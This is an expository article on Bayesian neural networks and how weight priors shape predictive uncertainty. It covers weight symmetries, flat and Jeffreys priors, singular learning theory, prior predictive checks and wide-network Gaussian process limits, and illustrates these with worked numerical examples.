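# Bayesian neural networks: choosing priors that give meaningful predictive uncertainty

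## What a Bayesian neural network is and what uncertainty it reports

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine which function it computes, whereas an ordinary network has a single value for each weight. It predicts by averaging the outputs from many weight settings drawn from this distribution. The spread among those outputs measures how uncertain the prediction remains because the data don't fully determine the weights.

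Interest in Bayesian neural networks comes from the tendency of ordinary networks to make overconfident predictions. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the main limits of standard deep learning and cites a 2019 result by Hein and colleagues. The result concerns classifiers built from rectified linear units, the common kind, which pass positive values through and output zero otherwise. When a training input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, such a classifier's confidence can climb towards certainty, although no training example lies nearby. A Bayesian network should become less certain far from the training data. How much less certain depends partly on the prior, a distribution over the weights chosen before seeing any data.

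### From weights to predictions

A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\phi$ to every entry of the result:

$$h^{(\ell)}(x) = \phi\big(W^{(\ell)} h^{(\ell-1)}(x)\big), \qquad h^{(0)}(x) = x.$$

The final layer usually leaves out $\phi$. The entries of all the matrices form one long vector $w$, and the network is a function $f(x; w)$. In modern networks, $w$ has millions or billions of entries.

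A Bayesian treatment adds two ingredients. The first is the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the observed outputs for particular weights and inputs. When the output is a number, the usual choice is a Gaussian centred on the network's output,

$$p(y \mid x, w) = \mathcal{N}\big(y;\, f(x; w),\, \sigma^2\big),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in $y$. When the output is a class, the network produces one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. For a dataset $D$ of independent pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, the likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the product of the individual terms. It takes the recorded inputs as exact, so error in $x$ has no place in the standard model.

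The second ingredient is the prior $p(w)$. The default is the isotropic Gaussian prior, which gives every weight an independent normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance $s^2$. Bayes' rule combines the two:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\, p(w)\, dw.$$

The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution over weights given the data. The denominator, the marginal likelihood, is the probability of the data averaged over the prior. It does not depend on $w$, so it does not change the shape of the posterior, but it is useful for comparing priors or models.

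To predict the output $y^*$ at a new input $x^*$, the model averages over the posterior:

$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y^* \mid x^*, w_m).$$

This is the predictive distribution. A computer evaluates the sum on the right by drawing $M$ weight settings from the posterior, running the network once with each, and averaging the resulting probabilities.

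### Weight decay, and what averaging adds

Ordinary training looks for a single good $w$. It minimises the error on the training data, often with an added penalty on large weights that practitioners call weight decay. The procedure has an exact Bayesian reading. Take the logarithm of Bayes' rule with the Gaussian likelihood and the isotropic Gaussian prior, and multiply by $-2\sigma^2$:

$$-2\sigma^2 \log p(w \mid D) = \sum_i \big(y_i - f(x_i; w)\big)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{s^2} \sum_j w_j^2 + \text{constant}.$$

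The right-hand side is the squared error plus weight decay of strength $\sigma^2/s^2$. Training with weight decay is therefore a search for the single most probable weight setting under a Gaussian prior, and a narrower prior means a heavier penalty. A Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero, penalizes the absolute values of the weights, and a flat prior gives no penalty.

A network trained this way therefore has a prior, even if nobody thought of it as one. It still isn't fully a Bayesian neural network because, as Arbel and colleagues point out, a point estimate skips the averaging.

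Averaging over the posterior changes the predictions. Suppose a two-class classifier has a posterior split evenly between two weight settings, which give scores of 1 and 5 for some input. These scores correspond to probabilities of 73% and 99%, which average to 86%. A single network with the middle score of 3 would give 95%. MacKay (1992), in *The Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks*, called this effect "moderation" of the most probable classifier's outputs and found that a simple approximation to the average improved performance.

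### Two kinds of uncertainty

For a numerical output, the law of total variance splits the variance of the predictive distribution into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(y^* \mid x^*, D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w \mid D}\big[\operatorname{Var}(y^* \mid x^*, w)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_{w \mid D}\big(\mathbb{E}[y^* \mid x^*, w]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

With the Gaussian likelihood above, the first term is $\sigma^2$ and the second is the variance of $f(x^*; w)$ over the posterior. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, and more data of the same kind cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which function is right, and more data can reduce it.

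The lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) illustrate aleatoric uncertainty with repeated ruler measurements of a table, each as noisy as the last. They illustrate epistemic uncertainty with a classifier trained on a hundred dogs and one cat, which does badly on cats until it is trained on more pictures of them. Across the sampled networks, the notes compute aleatoric uncertainty as the mean of the variances and epistemic uncertainty as the variance of the means. Where the noise level varies with the input, the network can have a second output that estimates $\sigma^2(x)$. A class label has no variance in the ordinary sense, so one option for classification is to make the same split on the scores before the softmax.

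The epistemic term measures how much predictions differ across the weight settings that remain probable under the posterior. If all of these settings are wrong in the same way, the term is small. This limitation is easiest to see in a model with only one weight.

### One slope, three priors

Take the model $y = wx + \text{noise}$, with noise variance 1 and a Gaussian prior on the slope $w$ with mean 0 and variance $s^2$. There is one observation, $x = 1$ and $y = 2$. This is a Bayesian linear regression, which has an exact solution. The precisions (the inverses of the variances) of the prior and the observation add up, so the posterior is Gaussian with

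$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{1 + 1/s^2}, \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{2}{1 + 1/s^2}.$$

At $x = 3$ the value of the function is $3w$, and its standard deviation is three times that of the slope.

| Prior variance | Posterior mean of slope | Posterior variance of slope | Mean prediction at x = 3 | Standard deviation of the function at x = 3 | Standard deviation of a new y at x = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
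| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 2.12 | 2.35 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.99 | 5.94 | 2.99 | 3.15 |

Every row has the same data and likelihood, so the differences in the prediction and its error bar come from the prior alone. Training with weight decay would find the posterior means in the second column, because the mean of a Gaussian is also its most probable value. But it would report only the noise, a standard deviation of 1, in all three cases.

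More data would remove much of this effect of the prior. With a hundred observations at $x = 1$, prior variances of 1 and 100 both give a standard deviation of about 0.30 for the function at $x = 3$. This might suggest that priors matter only for tiny datasets, and Arbel and colleagues ask whether the details of a network's prior matter when datasets are enormous.

Adding a second weight shows that a large dataset doesn't always remove the prior's influence. Let $y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \text{noise}$, and suppose $x_2$ is zero in every training example. The posterior for $w_2$ is then exactly its prior, however many examples there are. At a new input with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 3$, the function has a standard deviation of $3s$, which is 3 under the prior with $s = 1$ and 30 under the prior with $s = 10$. A network with more weights than training examples can have many combinations of weights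 that the data don't constrain.

The epistemic term does not include error from wrong model assumptions. In the one-slope model, ten thousand observations at $x = 1$ reduce the epistemic standard deviation at $x = 3$ to 0.03, even though there are no observations there. The standard deviation is this small because the model assumes that the function is a straight line through the origin. If the true function bends, the standard deviation does not reflect the resulting error. Statisticians use the term misspecification for a mismatch between the model and the process that generated the data.

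### Distributions over functions

A prior on the slope $w$ is also a prior on lines, because each value of $w$ defines a line. This is a simple case of a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its mean function and its kernel, which gives the covariance between the function's values at any two inputs, determine it completely.

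For the line, the mean is zero and the kernel is $k(x, x') = s^2 x x'$, so the error bar widens in proportion to $|x|$. Other kernels give smooth or jagged curves. A modeller can choose a kernel by thinking directly about the function, but there is no obvious way to do this with a prior on network weights.

### Computing the posterior

In a neural network, $f$ is nonlinear in the weights, so the integrals in Bayes' rule and in the predictive distribution have no closed form. Every Bayesian neural network in use therefore relies on some approximation.

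Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples from the posterior by simulating a particle moving over a surface defined by the posterior, with the gradient as the force. It approaches the exact posterior if it runs long enough, but each step needs gradients over the entire dataset, which takes too much computation for most networks. Stochastic-gradient sampling reduces the computation by estimating each gradient from a small random batch of data. It also adds noise to the updates, so that the weights it passes through are approximate posterior samples.

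Mean-field variational inference approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution, usually an independent Gaussian for each weight, and adjusts the means and variances to match the posterior as closely as possible. The Laplace approximation first finds the most probable weights by ordinary training, then fits a Gaussian around them, with a width that depends on how sharply the posterior curves at that point.

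Dropout switches off random units in a network during training. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at prediction time, so repeated runs give different outputs, which are then averaged. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several copies of one network, typically five, trained from different random starting weights.

Building an ensemble does not involve sampling from a posterior, and researchers disagree on whether to call it a rough Bayesian approximation or a separate method. Even so, Arbel and colleagues write that Bayesian approaches often struggle to outperform ensembles.

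The approximation method also affects the reported uncertainty. Valdenegro-Toro compared several methods on training sets of increasing size from a noisy sine curve. With more data, a deep ensemble's uncertainty shrank clearly, as epistemic uncertainty should, while Monte Carlo dropout's stayed about the same. Treating the weights as independent also tends to make the posterior too narrow. An odd error bar may therefore come from the prior, the approximation or both, which makes the prior's effect hard to isolate.

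### Why a slope is easier than a weight

Yarin Gal's thesis chapter *The Language of Uncertainty* traces the basic idea of Bayesian neural networks to a 1987 paper by John Denker and colleagues, who put a uniform prior over a network's weights and gave zero probability to every weight setting that contradicted the training data. In 1992, David MacKay made the approach practical with the Laplace approximation. In *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, he used the marginal likelihood to choose the strength of weight decay and found that this likelihood tracked performance on new data when the model suited the problem.

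Neal's 1994 doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (published as a book in 1996), introduced HMC to Bayesian neural networks. HMC makes no assumption about the shape of the posterior. Neal could reproduce only some of MacKay's experiments, and Gal suspects that errors in the Laplace approximation caused the failures.

MacKay and Neal both had trouble with the prior. Gal recounts that MacKay's marginal likelihood stopped tracking performance when several layers had to share one prior. A shared prior gives low probability to networks with large weights near the input and small ones near the output, and there was no good reason to rule such networks out. Neal described the difficulty more generally in his thesis abstract, writing that the prior over network parameters "has no obvious relation to our prior knowledge".

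If a linear model predicts a flat's price $y$ from its floor area $x$, the slope $w$ is the price of one more square metre. Someone who knows the local market can say that a prior with most of its mass near zero is absurd, and can debate how wide the prior should be. A weight in the third layer of an image classifier has no such interpretation, because its effect depends on all the other weights and different weight settings can compute exactly the same function.

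*A Noninformative Prior for Neural Networks* argues that a modeller who cannot interpret a network's parameters may do better with a prior that reflects this ignorance, even an improper one, whose total probability is infinite. But a modeller cannot draw weights from an improper prior, and so cannot see which functions it favours before the data arrive. An improper prior also undermines model comparison by marginal likelihood. Neal instead worked out what kinds of function a given weight prior produces as a network becomes very wide.

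*The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) still gives an independent Gaussian on each weight as the typical prior. According to Arbel and colleagues, no theory shows it to be better than the alternatives. It is appealing because its mathematics is convenient and well studied.

The benchmark in *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty-aware machine learning, is a representative recent setup. It uses mean-field variational inference and averages each prediction over 100 weight samples. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the prior on each weight has mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. For the much larger ImageNet, the prior is centred on the weights of an already trained network, with a standard deviation of 0.05. No fact about photographs would justify choosing 0.2 or 1 instead of 0.5, at least when each weight is considered separately.

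## Why the weights have no fixed meaning

Different weight settings can compute the same function, so the value of a single weight is not a property of that function. Statisticians call a model identifiable if each distribution it can produce comes from only one parameter setting, and neural networks are not identifiable. A prior over weights divides its probability among the duplicate settings, so the probability it gives a function depends on how many duplicates there are and where they lie in weight space.

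### Swapping units and flipping signs

A network with one hidden layer of $M$ units computes

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{M} v_j\, \phi\big(u_j^\top x + b_j\big),$$

where $u_j$ holds the incoming weights of unit $j$, $b_j$ is its bias (a constant added to the unit's input) and $v_j$ is its outgoing weight. The order of the terms does not affect the sum. If two units exchange all their weights, the function stays the same, and $M$ units have $M!$ possible orders.

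Many networks use tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, as $\phi$. Because $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, reversing the signs of $u_j$, $b_j$ and $v_j$ together also leaves the function unchanged. The signs can be reversed for each unit independently, so $2^M$ sign combinations give the same function.

A layer of 10 tanh units therefore has $2^{10} \times 10! = 3{,}715{,}891{,}200$ equivalent weight settings. For 128 units, Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues (2023) give a count of $1.31 \times 10^{254}$ in *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry*. In deeper networks, the total is the product of the counts for each hidden layer. According to *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso* (2020), swaps and flips are the only sources of duplicates in a tanh network with one hidden layer, one output and no redundant units.

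The isotropic Gaussian prior gives all these copies the same density because it depends only on the sum of the squared weights. Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993), in *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces*, showed that the copies of an optimum all lie on one sphere. The copies also have the same likelihood, so the posterior repeats every peak billions of times. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, collected 10,000 trained versions of a network with two hidden units, and the main peak appeared twice in a plot of the output weights.

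The posterior mean of a weight is therefore not a useful estimate in a neural network. In the one-slope model, the posterior mean of 1.98 was a sensible guess at the slope. In a tanh network, each hidden weight is as likely to be positive as negative under the exact posterior, so its mean is zero however much data there is. A network built from these mean weights would output a constant. Averaging the predictions still works, because sign-flipped copies of a network all make the same predictions.

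Swaps and flips do little harm to the prior itself, because practically every function has the same number of copies and so the relative probabilities of functions don't change. Wiese and colleagues proved that a reference set with one representative of each group of copies is enough to compute the predictive distribution. The copies mainly make sampling harder, although predictions differ less between HMC chains than weights do. A constraint such as sorting the units by their biases removes many of the copies, and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes how this shrinks the search space.

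### Rescaling in ReLU networks

Multiplying the input of a rectified linear unit (ReLU) by a positive number $c$ multiplies its output by $c$. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. This holds for every positive $c$, so the equivalent weight settings form a continuous curve.

A unit with one input, no bias, a positive incoming weight $a$ and an outgoing weight $b$ computes a line with slope $ab$ when its input is positive. The table shows three settings of $a$ and $b$ that give a slope of 1. The last column gives the standard deviation of the slope if $a$ and $b$ vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.1.

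| Incoming weight | Outgoing weight | Prior density relative to the first row | Standard deviation of the slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻²² | 1.00 |

The standard Gaussian density falls exponentially with $(a^2 + b^2)/2$, which is 1 in the first row and 50.005 in the last. The last pair therefore has a density about $e^{49}$ times lower than the first, although both pairs fit any dataset equally well.

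The density on the curve is highest where the two weights have equal size, because $(a^2 + b^2)/2 \geq |ab|$, with equality only when $|a| = |b|$. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026) call this effect balancedness in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*. It comes from the squares in the Gaussian formula, not from the data. A prior that treated all rescalings alike would have a density proportional to $1/|ab|$, which is improper.

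Even training with weight decay does not find the balanced point, which is the rescaling with the smallest sum of squared weights. Laurent and colleagues proved that each ReLU network has exactly one such rescaling. They computed it for trained networks of 392 parameters, and none of the networks had reached it. Weight decay is supposed to lead to the most probable weights, but each of these networks had infinitely many rescaled versions that compute the same function and have higher posterior density.

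### Adding up the probability of a function

What matters for predictions is the prior probability of a function, which is the total over all the weight settings that produce it. For the single ReLU unit, the prior density of a slope $\beta$ is an integral along the curve $ab = \beta$:

$$p(\beta) = \int_0^\infty p_a(a)\; p_b\!\left(\frac{\beta}{a}\right) \frac{1}{a}\, da.$$

Here $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the priors on the two weights, and the factor $1/a$ converts a density over $b$ into a density over the slope. The most probable pair for a slope of 1 is $(1, 1)$, and for a slope of 4 it is $(2, 2)$. Comparing only these two pairs would make the smaller slope about 20 times as probable as the larger one, but the integral gives a ratio of about 38. So even with two weights, the density at a single weight setting is a poor guide to the probability of the function it produces.

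Approximate posteriors often go wrong here because many of them place a Gaussian around one weight setting, and the choice of setting affects the result. In the last column of the table, the same spread in the weights makes the slope seven times as uncertain around $(10, 0.1)$ as around $(1, 1)$. Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, argue that uncertainty about the weights therefore no longer corresponds to uncertainty about the function. They propose a sampling method that follows the geometry of the network's function, and report that it fits the posterior better.

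### More weights than the function needs

Most networks are also overparameterized, meaning they have many more weights than they need to fit their data. Arbel and colleagues recount that even a two-layer network with more parameters than training examples can match any outputs on those examples.

Spare units create more sets of weights that give the same function. One ReLU unit can be split into two copies, with all the weights of one copy multiplied by $\sqrt{\rho}$ and those of the other by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, for any $\rho$ between 0 and 1. The copies contribute shares $\rho$ and $1-\rho$ of the original output, so the function and its likelihood are unchanged. The sum of squared weights is also unchanged, so every split has the same density under the Gaussian prior.

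Even so, the posterior does not treat all splits equally. How likely each split is depends on how much probability accumulates in the space immediately around it (*On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, 2026). For networks with one hidden layer, Kobialka and colleagues showed that, near the set of equivalent settings, the shares follow a symmetric Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over proportions that add up to one) with parameter $(p+1)/2$, where $p$ is the number of inputs. With one input, all splits between two copies are equally likely. With 100 inputs, each copy has a share of about 50%, give or take 5 percentage points, a preference for even splits that the modeller never chose.

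Like the unconstrained weight in the linear model, a network's weights keep their prior distribution in directions that do not affect the fit. Kobialka and colleagues derived this from a local Gaussian approximation, then drew up to 10 million posterior samples to examine the weights directly. In the middle layers of deep networks, the distributions of individual weights looked almost exactly like the Gaussian prior. But strong correlations between weights remained, which showed that the networks had learned from the data. Because this learning is in combinations of weights, a histogram of one weight can miss it completely.

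Networks can also be nearly equivalent without any exact symmetry. In *Priors for Neural Networks*, Lee mentions Robinson's example of two networks, each with three hidden units, that fit almost the same curve with completely different parameter values.

### Flat priors are not neutral

A flat prior gives every value the same density. A prior that is flat under one parameterization of a network can be far from flat under another, so a flat prior does not necessarily express ignorance.

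A unit that computes $\tanh(ax)$ can be described by the weight $a$, which is the steepness of its transition from −1 to 1, or by $t = 1/a$, the width of that transition. If the steepness lies between 0.1 and 10, so does the width. A flat prior on either quantity is meant to express ignorance about the same set of functions, but the probability that the width is greater than 1 is 9% if the prior is flat on the steepness and 91% if it is flat on the width.

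This happens because changing variables from $a$ to $t$ multiplies the density by $|da/dt|$, which is not constant. This factor can also move the density's peak, so the most probable weights depend on the parametrization too (*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, 2023).

A flat prior can also contradict known facts. *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood* (Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt, 2017) discusses a survey of about 3,000 people in which the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have daughters, with a standard error of 3.3 points. With a flat prior on the difference, the posterior probability that attractive parents have more daughters is 99.2%. This prior amounts to a strong claim that large differences are plausible, but the share of girls among births hardly varies between populations,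 and known differences are around half a point. A prior with a standard deviation of 0.1 points reduces the estimate from 8 points to 0.007.

A flat prior on a neural network's weights may not give a valid posterior. Lee considers logistic hidden units, which are S-shaped like tanh. As an incoming weight grows, the unit turns into a step, and beyond some point a larger weight changes nothing at the training inputs. The likelihood then levels off above zero, so its integral under a flat prior is infinite. Hidden units whose outputs are linearly dependent cause a similar problem. Lee bounds the incoming weights and excludes nearly dependent units, which loses little because the excluded functions are numerically indistinguishable from those that remain.

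### Jeffreys priors

The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior that does not depend on the description:

$$p_J(w) \propto \sqrt{\det I(w)}.$$

$I(w)$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small changes in the parameters affect the distribution of the data. Changing from $a$ to $t$ multiplies the Fisher information by $(da/dt)^2$, so its square root is multiplied by $|da/dt|$, as the rule for densities requires.

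Lee derived Jeffreys priors for networks with one hidden layer. When computed jointly for all parameters, the prior contains the noise precision (one over the noise variance) raised to the power $((r+2)k - 1)/2$, for $r$ inputs and $k$ hidden units. With 5 inputs and 10 units the power is 34.5, so the prior heavily favours tiny noise. Computing the prior separately for each group of parameters avoids this large power. But both versions are improper and give improper posteriors, so they need the same kind of truncation as the flat prior. They also depend on the training inputs, because the Fisher information does.

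Lee then compared five priors on one dataset, predicting ground-level ozone from the day of the year. Two of them, a weight decay prior and a hierarchical prior by Müller and Rios Insua, gave smooth curves. The flat prior, a Jeffreys prior and Neal's hierarchical prior gave curves that followed more of the variation in the data. Lee picked some of the settings to illustrate the range of behaviour, so we can't use the comparison to rank the priors. But the choice of prior visibly changed the fitted curve on an ordinary regression problem.

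### Singular models and large datasets

In a regular model, enough data will overwhelm the prior, which is the usual reason not to worry about priors. The posterior becomes a narrow Gaussian around one parameter setting, and the prior hardly varies across such a small region. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, define a model as regular if it is identifiable and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite, meaning that every small change in the parameters affects the predictions. All other models are singular. Murfet and colleagues showed that ReLU networks fail the second condition at all nontrivial weight settings, and according to *The Loss Kernel* (2025), networks of virtually any architecture are singular.

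Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for such models. The best weights form a set rather than a single point. This set can cross itself or have sharp corners, and the posterior around it may not look Gaussian however much data there is. In the theory, the learning coefficient $\lambda$ replaces the number of parameters $d$ (Watanabe, 2022, *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*). It measures how quickly the prior probability of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the allowed error $\varepsilon$ decreases. This probability falls roughly as $\varepsilon^\lambda$.

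A regular model with $d$ parameters has $\lambda = d/2$. The two-weight model $y = abx + \text{noise}$ has $\lambda = 1/2$, so it behaves like a model with one parameter. If the true slope is zero, the best weights lie on the lines $a = 0$ and $b = 0$, and there is extra volume of near-optimal weights where the lines cross. Under standard Gaussian priors on both weights, the slope has a 3.6% chance of lying within 0.01 of zero, compared with 0.8% for a single slope weight with the same prior.

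With $n$ observations, the expected error of the Bayesian predictive distribution exceeds that of the best weights by about $\lambda/n$. The marginal likelihood penalizes model complexity by about $\lambda \log n$, instead of the $(d/2)\log n$ in the standard formula. This is why *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) warns that a parameter count gives little insight into how strongly Bayesian model comparison penalizes complexity.

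Under these formulas, part of the usual argument still holds. All priors with a smooth, positive density around the best weights have the same $\lambda$, so if the dataset is large enough for the network, the choice among them has little effect on predictions for inputs like the training inputs. Jeffreys' prior is not one of these priors because it is zero at the singularities, and Watanabe shows that $\lambda$ is then at least $d/2$. Jeffreys' prior therefore solves the problem of descriptions but loses the predictive advantage of singular models.

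More data narrows the posterior around the set of best weights but not along it, so the prior also continues to determine how the posterior spreads along the set. Gelman and colleagues make this point about poorly identified models in general. The spread affects predictions only if the weights in the set compute different functions away from the training inputs, as they did in the linear model with an unconstrained weight.

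### When a weight prior does have a meaning

Some weights are easier to interpret than these examples suggest. *Hierarchical Bayesian physics-augmented neural networks for populations of hyperelastic laws* (2026) uses a small network to model materials that undergo large elastic deformations. After standardization, the inputs lie within a few units of zero. The hidden units use softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and each unit's bias helps set the deformation at which its output changes from flat to linear. A Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 9 on each bias allows this change to happen anywhere in the tested range or outside it, so a modeller can debate the choice of prior in physical terms. But the onset also depends on the incoming weight, through the ratio of the bias to that weight, so the priors on the two can only be interpreted together.

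Weights in the last layer are also easier to interpret. Lee notes that if the incoming weights of the hidden units are fixed, fitting the outgoing weights is exactly a linear regression. Each outgoing weight is then the change in the output for one unit of change in a hidden feature. But the features change during training, so the meaning of each weight changes too.

Kobialka and colleagues defend the isotropic Gaussian prior more broadly. It is unchanged by swaps and sign flips, and among rescaled versions of the same network it favours balanced weights. In their experiments, predictive quality levelled off after about 10 to 20 sampling chains, which suggests that the posteriors are practical to explore. These are good reasons to expect the computation to work, but they do not establish that the prior favours plausible functions.

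Gelman and colleagues argue that a prior has meaning only together with a likelihood, and that a modeller should judge a prior by asking whether the two combined could generate the kind of data the problem is likely to produce. They warn against checking parameters one at a time. Under a standard Gaussian prior, a single weight probably lies between −2 and 2, but a vector of a million independent weights almost certainly has a length within 3 of 1,000. A network's architecture is part of its likelihood, so the same Gaussian prior can produce smooth functions in one network and erratic ones in another. A modeller can find out which by drawing weights from the prior, running the network and looking at the resulting functions.

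## What a Gaussian prior on the weights implies about the function

Statisticians call this procedure a prior predictive check. Each draw of the weights gives one function, and a few dozen draws give a good idea of the induced function prior. The check uses no training outputs, so the modeller can change the prior afterwards without using the data twice. The check can use the real inputs, because the standard model takes them as given.

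The modeller then compares the sampled functions with ordinary knowledge. For example, a prior for a network that predicts tomorrow's temperature is bad if half of the sampled functions exceed 500 degrees somewhere in the country, even if a standard Gaussian on each weight looked harmless. For a fully connected ReLU network, the modeller can calculate some of the prior's effect on the function without sampling.

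### The variance from layer to layer

Let every weight have mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2$, and every bias mean zero and variance $\sigma_b^2$, all independent. Each hidden layer has $n$ units. Unit $i$ of the next layer receives

$$z_i^{(\ell+1)} = b_i + \sum_{j=1}^{n} W_{ij}\,\phi\big(z_j^{(\ell)}\big).$$

Write $K_\ell$ for the variance of $z^{(\ell)}$ under the prior. The terms of the sum are uncorrelated, because each contains its own weight with mean zero, so their variances add up to $n\,\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)^2]$. The distribution of $z$ is symmetric around zero, and ReLU replaces the negative half with zeros, which halves the mean square: $\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)^2] = K_\ell/2$. This gives the recursion

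$$K_{\ell+1} = \sigma_b^2 + \frac{n\,\sigma_w^2}{2}\,K_\ell, \qquad K_1 = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\lVert x\rVert^2.$$

It is exact for networks of any width.

In a network with four hidden layers of 50 units and a standard Gaussian prior on every weight and bias, the factor $n\sigma_w^2/2$ is 25, so at the origin each hidden layer multiplies the variance by 25 and adds 1. The right-hand column shows the same network with each layer's weight variance set to one over its number of inputs, which makes the factor 1/2.

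| Variance of | All weights and biases N(0, 1) | Weight variance 1/(inputs to the layer) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input to hidden layer 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input to hidden layer 2 | 26 | 1.5 |
| Input to hidden layer 3 | 651 | 1.75 |
| Input to hidden layer 4 | 16,276 | 1.875 |
| Output | 406,901 | 1.9375 |

The standard deviation of the output is about 638 in the first case and 1.39 in the second. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) use this network as their example and give a standard deviation on the order of 1,000. They call this orders of magnitude too large for normalized data, whose outputs have a standard deviation of 1. They also concede that an unreasonable prior and poor approximate inference could together produce useful error bars by accident, though these would have little to do with the exact Bayesian answer.

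Adding a fifth hidden layer while keeping the N(0, 1) prior would raise the output's prior standard deviation to about 3,200. A standard Gaussian on each weight is therefore a different assumption about the function for every width and depth. Dividing the weight variance by the number of inputs $n$ to each layer removes the dependence on width. A variance of $2/n$, known as He scaling, also offsets the halving by ReLU, so the output variance grows with depth only through the biases.

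### Very wide networks become Gaussian processes

The recursion gives the spread of the function at one input but not its shape. The shape depends on the joint distribution of the function's values at several inputs, which Neal found for very wide networks.

Consider a single hidden layer of $M$ units,

$$f(x) = c + \sum_{j=1}^{M} v_j\,\phi\big(u_j^\top x + b_j\big),$$

and give each outgoing weight $v_j$ the variance $\sigma_v^2/M$, so that the total variance stays fixed as $M$ grows. At a given input, $f$ is a sum of many small, independent terms with the same distribution, and the central limit theorem makes the sum Gaussian. The theorem applies equally to the vector of values at any finite set of inputs, so the function is a Gaussian process. The mean is zero. The kernel is

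$$k(x, x') = \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_v^2\,\mathbb{E}_{u,b}\big[\phi(u^\top x + b)\,\phi(u^\top x' + b)\big].$$

The limit does not depend on the number of units or on the shape of the prior on the outgoing weights. A Laplace prior and a Gaussian prior with the same variance lead to the same limit. Fortuin (2021), in *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning*, notes that the result holds for any independent prior with finite variance. With infinite variance, the limit is a different process with much heavier tails.

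Later work extended the argument to deep networks. The kernel of each layer then follows from that of the layer below:

$$k^{(\ell+1)}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(z)\,\phi(z')\big],$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are jointly Gaussian with the variances and covariance given by $k^{(\ell)}$, and $\sigma_w^2$ now stands for the weight variance multiplied by the number of inputs to the layer. For ReLU, the expectation has a closed form,

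$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(z)\,\phi(z')\big] = \frac{\sqrt{k(x,x)\,k(x',x')}}{2\pi}\,\big(\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big),$$

with $\cos\theta$ equal to the correlation between $z$ and $z'$. Setting $x = x'$ gives back the variance recursion. Fortuin lists similar limits for convolutional and attention networks.

The formula shows that a prior with a sensible variance can still produce functions that barely depend on the input. For two opposite inputs, $x$ and $-x$, of typical length for standardized data, the scaled prior from the right-hand column of the table gives a variance of 2 in every layer. The correlation between the values at the two inputs is 0 in the first hidden layer, then rises to 0.66, 0.86 and 0.94, and reaches 0.97 at the output. The function's value at either input has a standard deviation of 1.41, but the difference between the two values has a standard deviation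 of only 0.34. A typical draw from this prior is therefore almost flat, though its level varies considerably between draws.

The flatness comes from the biases, since each one adds the same random amount at every input. Without biases and with He scaling, the variance at both inputs is again 2, but the two outputs have a correlation of 0.60 and their difference has a standard deviation of 1.26. But a ReLU network without biases is always zero at the origin, so this prior leaves no uncertainty there. Checking the variance at one input would reveal neither problem.

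The limit is useful for inference because it holds for the exact posterior as well as the prior. Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) supplied the missing proof in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*. The approximation can be good at modest widths. Foong and colleagues found that, on a small dataset with two clusters of inputs, the HMC posterior of a network with one hidden layer of 50 units was almost indistinguishable from that of the limiting Gaussian process.

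### What the limit leaves out

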